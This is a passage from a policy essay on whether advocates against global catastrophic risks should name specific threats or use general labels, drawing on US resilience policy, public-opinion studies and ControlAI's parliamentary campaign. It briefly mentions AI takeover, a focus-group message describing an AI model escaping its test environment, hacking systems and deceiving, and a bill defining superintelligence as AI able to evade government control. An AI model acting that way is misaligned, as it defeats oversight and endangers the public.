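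Trump's advisers seem to have objected mainly to the cost and to who was paying. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the order had called for, argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" because disasters cost taxpayers more every year. It criticizes the federal government for becoming the main payer for even routine incidents and calls for states, companies and families to do more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* had similarly described the order as a possible transfer of responsibility and funding from FEMA to the states.

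Both parties had supported all-hazards policy before this. The documents Trump told officials to review include orders and directives issued under Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. That history did not protect the policy once Trump linked it to federal spending he wanted to cut.

A more important line in the strategy for people concerned with global catastrophes directs officials to base their estimates on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". A budget official could easily consider a supervolcano or an AI takeover fantastical, and neither has a recent precedent. The strategy does reserve a federal role for events that no state can manage alone, which includes every global catastrophe. It discusses AI only as a technology to build and use, and the only unusual natural hazard it mentions is space weather.

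### The National Risk Register

Trump also ordered a National Risk Register, which would identify and quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users". Intelligence agencies, investors and the people who write the federal budget would use its numbers. The register was due in November 2025, but the resilience strategy, published about a year late in June 2026, still described it as something to be implemented.

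A register that compares very different risks in one place would be close to a national risk assessment, Sepasspour's leading example of overarching catastrophic risk policy. The White House therefore dropped the all-hazards label but kept one of the tools that all-hazards advocates most want. Its register could end up much narrower than the one those advocates want, though. "Natural and malign" does not clearly include accidents, such as a laboratory leak or an AI system that causes harm its developers never intended. Officials also have to quantify the risks, and the estimates that RAND collected for nuclear war differ enormously. An official who has been warned against speculation may find it easier to leave out a risk that is so hard to quantify.

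The register is easy to confuse with FEMA's older National Risk Index, which scores American counties for 18 natural hazards but leaves out pandemics, war and AI. The Government Accountability Office's *Disaster Risk* (2026), requested by Peters and a member of the House, recommended that FEMA test how changes in the index's data and methods affect the scores. The Department of Homeland Security declined because it planned no further updates to the data. The administration wanted risk data to guide spending, but it no longer planned to update some of its best data.

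### An all-hazards agency in a party fight

A general mission did not keep FEMA out of politics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, and he set up a council to review it, which approved its final report in May 2026. House Democrats have investigated the use of FEMA's resources to support immigration enforcement, and they argue that this use left the country less ready for disasters.

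In March 2025 FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, said the agency had become a "catch-all" that took on work outside its authority. Trump's administration dismissed Hamilton and later brought him back to run the agency. In September 2026 he defined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" to protect life, property and the continuity of operations (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*). The new definition narrows the kind of work FEMA does, from preventing and recovering from disasters to coordinating the people who respond to them, but it doesn't exclude any hazard.

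Some Republicans have kept the term "all hazards." The Republican chairman of the House transportation committee and its senior Democrat introduced a bill to reform FEMA (National League of Cities, *FEMA Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would keep "all hazards" in the agency's mission, along with preparedness, recovery and mitigation (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *FEMA Act of 2025*, 2025). In May 2026 FEMA was still offering a course called "All-Hazards Emergency Planning" as communities prepared for the football World Cup (FEMA, 2026). Democratic and Republican leaders on the committee agreed on the phrase while their parties fought over the agency, which suggests that the phrase was not the source of the dispute.

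### AI divides both parties

Naming AI has caused plenty of conflict, much of it within the parties. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including 17 Republican governors, thought Congress was removing the only rules there were. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

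Republican leaders later tried to put a similar provision into the defence authorisation act, the same kind of law that had included the catastrophic risk provisions in 2022. They gave up in December 2025, and Trump instead signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Adding a measure to the defence act works well when hardly anyone objects to it, but governors and senators of both parties were watching this one.

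Unusually, the campaign groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules also support both Republicans and Democrats. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival is Public First, a network that two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded to support candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

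Voters' concern about AI also differed little by party in 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats expressing at least some trust. Since Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, that gap may reflect feelings about the government more than about AI, and it could reverse after an election.

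AI could still become a partisan issue. Parties sometimes take years to settle their positions on a new issue, and an expensive federal law could speed that up. But so far AI, a named and frightening technology, has produced coalitions that cross party lines. In 2025, for example, Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems.

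### When the government renames the threat

The Trump administration became more willing to address AI's dangers by name in 2026. In June it issued an order on testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, even as it warned against speculative scenarios in its resilience strategy that month. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anyone trying to interest this White House in catastrophic risk would probably have done better by talking about AI than about catastrophes in general.

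The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the day of the Accord. In November, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The White House site menu above the November press release *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" as a top priority, but still links to a site called AI.Gov.

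Researchers such as Baum and Barrett use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people. An official who now speaks of the risks of Super Intelligence could mean a machine that nobody can control or a faulty program for sorting benefit claims. Advocates who name a threat cannot control how others use the name, and this one has become somewhat less precise in official use. Members of one party may also come to avoid the term because they associate it with the other party's president, although it is too early to tell.

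### Covid-19 and the politics of pathogens

Covid-19 shows how badly a named threat can divide the parties. According to Pew, about 85 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. By the autumn of 2024, 66 per cent did, compared with 88 per cent of Democrats. Both parties used the name Covid-19, and they fought mostly over who was to blame for the outbreak and over school closures, masks and vaccine mandates, which placed heavy burdens on people who often doubted that the measures were necessary.

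Blame for Covid-19 has since made one biological risk a Republican cause. The White House website has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. He ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and paused funding for it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. He also told them to revise the federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

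Biosecurity specialists had wanted tighter control of both for years, and the imaginary Catastrophe Resilience Act described earlier would pay for that kind of screening. Here the measure advanced under a specific and rather angry label. Some virologists warned that a loose definition of dangerous research might stop useful work on vaccines, so the order's effect on risk depends heavily on how officials apply it.

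The parties were closer on substance than their language suggests. Joe Biden's administration had issued a policy on risky pathogen research and a framework for DNA screening in 2024, and Trump's order told officials to replace or revise both. Each party has therefore been willing to restrict experiments that could start a pandemic. Calling this "preventing another lab leak" will please many Republicans and irritate many Democrats, while "biosafety" implies nothing about how COVID-19 began. Both phrases name the threat, so an advocate can avoid a party quarrel by choosing a neutral specific term instead of a general one.

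### The label or the low cost?

The 2022 Act was general, cheap and obscure, and it placed no burdens on anyone outside the government, so it cannot show by itself which of these traits mattered. Comparing it with other measures partly separates their effects.

| | Little cost, burden or new authority | Substantial cost, burden or authority |
|---|---|---|
| General label | 2022 Act: voice vote in committee, little attention since | UN Emergency Platform: the Heritage Foundation's Schaefer called the plans a power grab. FEMA: the president wanted to dissolve it in its current form |
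| Named threat | AI Training Act of 2022: passed with sponsors from both parties | State AI laws: fights inside both parties. Covid-19 restrictions: lasting division between them |

The AI Training Act is the closest match, because Peters and Portman sponsored it too and the same Congress passed it. It named AI in its title, required training about the technology for federal officials who buy it, and imposed no requirements on companies. It became law in October 2022, two months before the defence act that contained the catastrophic risk provisions. The PREVENT Pandemics Act is a harder case, since it named a threat that had divided the country for more than two years. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored it, and it became law as part of a large spending act six days after the defence act. It did more than the catastrophic risk provisions, strengthening federal preparations and creating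 a White House pandemic office.

These comparisons suggest that low cost explains better than a general label why some measures avoid party conflict. A modest law passed even though it named a threat, while an expensive agency and a proposal for new authority met opposition despite their general labels. Six or seven cases chosen for their interest cannot settle the question, and the label may still have helped slightly, most plausibly with climate change.

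General laws also tend to require little of anyone. Preventing a catastrophe usually means stopping somebody from doing something, such as training a dangerous model or running a risky experiment, and a law that does so has to specify what it prohibits. A law about catastrophe in general can more easily order assessments, plans and exercises, which don't restrict companies or laboratories. General framing may therefore reduce conflict partly by steering legislators away from the measures that people would fight over. For AI, where most of the useful measures are preventive, that could mean giving up much of the benefit to win votes.

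A general law can be expensive if it pays for grain reserves or spare hospital beds, but Congress has seldom voted on such a law presented as protection against every catastrophe. FEMA's all-hazards request for 1984 was fairly similar, and Congress cut it by a third.

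## How do people respond when a threat is named or left unnamed?

British adults like the idea of reducing global catastrophic risk about as much as they like AI safety or preparing for pandemics, according to 2024 research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that surveys public opinion for charities and their funders. This suggests that a general name neither attracts nor repels many people. But the description of the general cause mentioned particular threats, and respondents said only what they liked, which may differ from what they would vote or campaign for. Researchers who have tested messages about AI have looked more closely at what people would do, and in their tests, mentioning human extinction tends to be least effective.

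### Three pilot studies

The British survey was the last of three pilots that Rethink Priorities ran to inform a debate among people who work on these problems about how to present their work. Some present it as AI safety or pandemic prevention. Others prefer a broader label, such as effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others) or longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority). Donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund paid for the research, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, also contributed.

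In the first pilot, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they liked "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area". Each cause had a moderate description and a more controversial one, and each person saw one of the two at random. The moderate text on AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial text warned of human extinction. The moderate text on pandemics was about stronger health systems, while the controversial text mentioned man-made illnesses and the possible destruction of humanity.

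The controversial wording usually made a cause less popular, but by very different amounts. It greatly reduced support for the welfare of farmed animals and of possible digital minds, but didn't noticeably change support for work on pandemics or climate change. Rethink Priorities put AI risk in neither group. The pandemic result is encouraging for people who want to talk openly about engineered pathogens. But Rethink Priorities suspects that Covid-19 had made talk of deadly pandemics seem less alarmist, and people have no similar experience of most other catastrophes.

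All eight causes tended to appeal most to Democrats and least to Republicans, with the widest gap on climate change. Both versions of each text named the cause, so the pilot can't show whether a general description would have narrowed the gap.

The second pilot addressed that question more directly by separating names from explanations. Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group saw only terms, such as "global catastrophic risk reduction", and rated them without looking anything up. Another saw only descriptions, and the third saw both. Most terms received lower ratings when shown alone, apparently because more people stayed neutral about phrases they did not understand. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" still did fairly well, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". People rated "existential security" relatively low and particularly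 disliked "longtermism", so responses to general names varied considerably.

In the pilots, the threats went unnamed only for the group that saw terms without descriptions. The general cause was more popular among people who read its description, which gave pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology as examples of the threats the field works on. The examples may have made the idea more appealing, but the description also told people what the phrase meant, and an explanation without examples might have worked just as well. A fair test would need a third version that explains the phrase without giving examples, perhaps "a field that prepares for events that could kill a large part of humanity".

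In the third pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and specific causes together, each with a name and a description, on a scale from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). The last column of the table gives the share of people expected to rate AI safety above the other item, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Item | Average rating | Share expected to prefer AI safety |
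|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness did about as well as the top two, while effective altruism and action on climate change scored close to effective giving. Generality alone can't explain the scores, because global catastrophic risk reduction was among the most popular items and longtermism, also a general idea, was easily the least popular. The researchers suggest that longtermism suffered from its abstract description of effects hundreds or thousands of years away, whereas global catastrophic risk reduction gained from its concrete examples.

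People were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction, with AI safety close behind. They were much less curious about pandemic preparedness, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

These results were hard to predict. Rethink Priorities invited users of Manifold, a prediction market, to bet on six of its findings before it released them, and the market's forecasts were wrong on four. For example, bettors wrongly expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction.

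The pilots were too small to detect modest differences, so "about equally" means only that no large gap appeared. Everyone in the third pilot also rated every item, which encourages comparison, whereas people who come across a campaign usually see only one label. Rethink Priorities itself advised against relying heavily on the findings until someone replicated them with more wordings.

### What people picture when nobody names a threat

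No such replication seems to have appeared, but Rethink Priorities has run larger surveys of how Americans rate causes. In the first wave of its *Pulse* survey, in the summer of 2024, 4,890 adults gave their views on ten causes, including existential risk, AI risk and pandemic preparedness as separate items. All three ranked in the bottom half for importance, well behind cancer research and mental health. Respondents still considered them important, and Jacomassi's *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* reports that even the lowest causes averaged 7.4 out of 10 in a second wave in early 2025. Each cause had only one description, so neither wave tests whether different wording would change the ratings.

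Party differences in the first wave depended heavily on the threat. Democrats rated the importance of climate change at 8.7 on average, and Republicans rated it at 5.8. The parties also differed substantially on pandemic preparedness, but hardly at all on AI risk. An American campaigner who worries about AI would therefore do little to avoid partisan division by using a general phrase instead of naming AI. The phrase might even do harm if it made Republicans think of climate change.

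People who hear a general phrase have to decide for themselves which threats it means. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), UK adults named, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Climate change was named by 58 per cent, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction by 42 per cent and pandemics by 37 per cent. Only 9 per cent named AI, about as many as named natural disasters. More people would probably name AI now, and Americans may answer differently. Still, a speaker in 2024 who said "existential risk" and meant AI probably made most of a British audience think of something else.

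### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to naming AI extinction in particular, arguing that talk of a speculative disaster draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim with 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain.

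Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

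People who read the extinction headlines became more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction and well within the range of chance. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

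This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not crowd out people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, because a survey respondent can worry about bias and extinction at once, while a committee that spends an afternoon on one has to postpone the other.

Longer exposure may change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a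 fifth lowered them. The survey is weak evidence of how a general audience would react, because it had no comparison group, the respondents had chosen to attend, and 93 per cent of them already thought the risk should be a global priority when they arrived.

### Concern without action

People can believe a warning without giving it priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, since someone may care about extinction and still rank the price of food above it, but a politician who reads these numbers will see little reason to act.

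Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this a "mobilization gap". It planned experiments on which harms make people willing to sign a petition or join a campaign, in a Manifund funding proposal titled *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Two groups of researchers have now tested messages for this purpose, and both found that messages about extinction did worst.

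Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups.

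The method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks the messages without showing how well any of them works, and even the one that comes last can persuade somebody. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups, and they argue for the kind of message that won. People's choices also measure what they expect would persuade them, which is not always what actually persuades them.

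Social Change Lab's trial addresses some of these weaknesses. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

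These figures deserve some caution because they come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to start with nearer harms. The essay also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60 per cent. The essay also compares an extinction protest that drew about 300 people in London with a petition against a data centre that collected 1,800 signatures in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison isn't very informative, because signing takes far less effort than marching.

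Jobs came first in the American test but in the middle in the British one. Differences in country, method or date could explain this. The two tests' agreement on extinction is more convincing because it held despite those differences.

Every message in both tests concerned AI, so neither test measured responses to a message about catastrophe in general. But Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for the failure of extinction messages would apply to general framing too. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. "Global catastrophic risk" is at least as remote from daily life as "AI could end humanity". It may have scored so well in the British pilot only because people find it easy to approve of something that requires nothing of them. The middling result for weapons of mass destruction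 is weak evidence that naming a concrete route to catastrophe works better than naming the catastrophe alone, although Trippenbach and colleagues thought world events had probably raised that score.

A message that doesn't move people to protest may still do no harm to support for a policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in which support for AI oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on the wording. In the same poll, 84 per cent agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. These figures may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for stronger AI rules and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them.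 Even if actual support is much lower, naming the loss of control does not seem to scare voters away from regulation.

None of these researchers took a single proposal and varied only whether it named a threat. Researchers could describe the same emergency food reserve to three groups, as protection against catastrophes, against catastrophes such as nuclear war and volcanic eruptions, or against nuclear war alone, and ask each group to sign a petition for it. The experiment would be cheap, and until somebody runs it, the case for naming or not naming threats to the public rests on indirect evidence.

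### Adapting to climate change without mentioning it

Climate adaptation provides another kind of evidence, because people have acted on the effects of climate change while avoiding the subject. Americans have an obvious reason to avoid it, which is that it divides them by party. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans in a March 2026 Pew survey wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

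Researchers use the term "agnostic adaptation" for dealing with the effects of climate change without acknowledging that it exists or that humans cause it. In *Avoiding Climate Change*, Koslov (2019) studied a case on Staten Island, the most conservative borough of New York City. After Hurricane Sandy damaged their homes in 2012, some residents campaigned for the government to buy them out so they could move away instead of rebuilding, and parts of the island got the buyouts. Admirers elsewhere praised the result as a model of managed retreat, the planned withdrawal of people from flood-prone places and one of the most radical forms of climate adaptation.

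The residents who had pushed for the buyouts were largely silent about climate change and did not think raising it would help them. Koslov found that their silence reduced conflict and made their demands easier for officials to deal with. It also left existing power relations in place, and the buyouts protected only a select few.

The last finding matters most to anyone who hopes to copy the approach. A likely reason is that the residents based their claim on what one storm had done to their own streets. Officials can easily grant such a claim because it has clear limits, but those limits exclude neighbourhoods that will flood in the next storm. An argument based on rising seas would have covered many more people and cost far more, so it might have failed. Koslov does not suggest that simply talking about climate change would have fixed the problem, since she thinks public talk about climate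 leaves out many of the same things.

State governments can fund preparation for the effects of climate change while rarely naming it in their laws. Since 2021, the Resilient Florida programme has given cities and counties money to prepare for flooding and sea level rise. In 2024 Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that removed most references to climate change from the state's statutes. The grants continued, and an engineer in Miami can raise a road without giving an opinion on why the water is rising.

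The arrangement works for roads and pumps because they deal with effects. It gives Florida no reason to cut its emissions, and a state that only adapted would have to keep raising the road. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, agnostic adaptation can supply response and resilience but not prevention.

### Threats that nobody has experienced

Staten Islanders asking for buyouts talked about the hurricane and their flooded houses but left out the cause of the danger. Florida's grants are also explicitly for flooding. These examples support choosing a neutral name for a specific hazard, much as "biosafety" avoids the quarrel over where Covid-19 came from. They lend little support to speaking of catastrophe in general.

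The residents could also stay silent because Sandy was already reason enough to move. Few catastrophic risks have had a recent local example like that. Pandemics have, and a hospital that wants spare beds can cite 2020 without discussing whether someone might engineer the next virus. Advocates of food reserves and backup power can cite ordinary storms and shortages. Nobody remembers anything like a supereruption or an AI takeover, so an advocate who leaves one unnamed needs another reason for the measure.

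Measures that help with many hazards can usually be justified by another reason. A town that stores food for floods will still have it after a volcanic eruption, although a reserve sized for floods would run out long before the ash cleared. Measures to prevent an AI disaster are harder to justify this way, since a rule that restricts AI companies has to specify what it restricts. Advocates who conceal their main concern also face the objection that the public is entitled to hear it, whereas the Staten Islanders were speaking for themselves about their own homes.

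People can fear something that has never happened if it resembles something that has. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, even though nobody had lived through such a war. They point out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many still remembered the bombing of European and Asian cities in the Second World War, so campaigners could connect nuclear war to destruction that people already knew about.

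AI incidents might now serve the same purpose. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the message that appealed to all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups cannot show whether these listeners would have accepted the warning about catastrophe just as readily if it had come first.

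## Why do some advocates insist on naming the threat?

Some people who worry about AI or engineered pathogens think that using a general label would keep them from getting the policies they want. They argue that different threats need different remedies, that officials forget a threat nobody mentions, that frank warnings persuade lawmakers, and that governments act urgently only once they have recognised a particular danger. The first argument follows from how laws work. The other three depend on how officials and politicians behave, and the evidence for them is weaker.

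### A ban has to define what it bans

A rule on testing AI models or screening orders for synthetic DNA imposes duties on particular people, so its drafters have to specify whom and what it covers. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI, gives an idea of how much detail this takes. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons in September 2026.

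ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition describes what a system could do, much as the Biological Weapons Convention describes a purpose. Because a prosecutor who waited for proof of these abilities might act too late, the draft adds three kinds of precursor that officials could look for earlier.

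| Precursor | What the draft lists | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and, as far as they know, what for |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all with little human direction | Make developers take prescribed precautions against improving them |
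| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Make it a crime to work on this intentionally |

Under the draft, a court could imprison someone for life for developing a superintelligence, or fine a company £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Such penalties would be unfair under a law against "catastrophic risk", because a company couldn't tell which research was illegal. Even the draft's specific wording leaves some doubt, because an improvement in one of the listed skills counts as "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful, and experts will sometimes disagree.

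The argument is sound for the text of a prohibition but weaker for the law's title or the campaign behind it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, describes an amendment that Sobel drafted in March 2026 with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined by effects such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. Its sponsors attached it to a government bill on cyber security, putting a targeted measure under a broader label, as the imaginary Catastrophe Resilience Act does with DNA screening.

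Resilience measures such as grain reserves also need less naming than prohibitions, and the portfolio that RAND recommended included both general and tailored measures.

### Threats that drop out of the plan

In August 2025 New Zealand's government published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, praised it for planning ahead and for accepting that some hazards could be catastrophic. But they found that the draft concentrated on natural hazards familiar in New Zealand. Although it also covered some biological and technological threats, it left out most global catastrophic risks, most conspicuously war.

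The omission matters because war could harm New Zealand in ways an earthquake would not. In earlier research, Boyd and Wilson concluded that a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would threaten the country mainly through a long breakdown in trade. Farmers would run short of fuel for their machinery, and a nuclear winter would reduce their harvests. New Zealand might also get none of the foreign help it could expect after an earthquake. A planner thinking only of earthquakes would therefore have little reason to consider some of the measures Boyd and Wilson suggest, such as making biofuel from canola and tallow.

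The United Nations has a similar gap. Its new hazard profiles list asteroid impacts, large volcanic eruptions and armed conflict, but not nuclear war. FEMA's all-hazards work also shifted towards familiar disasters.

Boyd and Wilson want officials to name the threats when they assess risks, and then to favour measures that work against many of them. They write that preparing specifically for every hazard is impossible and perhaps not even desirable. They want a law that guarantees basic needs such as water, food and energy during any global catastrophe, and they offer the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as a model. Their case supports an all-hazards policy with a better list of threats, and counts against using a general term with no list.

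A list can leave threats out too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It has no chapter on pandemics, although the foundation defines a global catastrophic risk as something that can threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. Biological weapons usually count as weapons of mass destruction, but natural pandemics and laboratory accidents do not. The AI heading is also much narrower than what ControlAI fears, since a company could lose control of an AI system with no military role.

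The foundation calls its list "five of the biggest risks", so it does not claim the list is complete. Still, someone who planned from these headings would remember asteroids and might forget influenza. Supporters of naming can reply that pandemics were left out because nobody named them, while supporters of general framing can answer that naming five threats made the sixth easier to miss. The 2022 US Act calls for officials to look beyond its examples, but this did little to widen the assessment that followed.

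### The case for candour

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who expect AI to cause human extinction should say so, particularly if they work in policy. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He wrote the essay shortly before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

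He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if someone seems embarrassed to mention extinction, they conclude that believing in the risk is embarrassing. He recalls a dinner where he encouraged other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with bigger worries, including a superintelligence that wiped everyone out, and thought the process could start within three years.

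Soares's main evidence is the response to his book. As he remembers it, he and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports less favourable results. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had yet endorsed it publicly. This suggests that a frank warning can convince politicians without making it safe for them to repeat it.

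Soares also disagrees with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He points out that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance objected to AI regulation because it might help China or protect established companies, the kind of objections people raise to regulating an ordinary industry. He also thinks a demand for annual reports looks suspicious when it comes from people who believe everyone might die.

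Soares accepts that both explanations fit the veto. His friend was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that frankness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023. A reader who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong distinguished stating a belief plainly from pressing the listener to agree. A speaker can state a belief plainly and still leave the listener free to think about it.

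### ControlAI's record with lawmakers

ControlAI has tried something close to Soares's advice on a larger scale. In December 2024 it began contacting British lawmakers it did not know to offer briefings on extinction risk. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says that the staff do this "without mincing words" and that by March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

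In Britain, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza. ControlAI had about three staff working on British lawmakers and had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5 per cent signed. That rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting, and it does not show how those who declined a meeting would have responded.

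ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the briefings. It reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who privately thinks extinction unlikely could still sign it. Its listed supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

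ControlAI still had lawmakers' support when it asked for more. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft, and they declare the conflict of interest. Their figures look less remarkable if one counts only MPs, who are harder to win than peers because they answer to voters and party managers. The rates below are simple averages calculated from their numbers.

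| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
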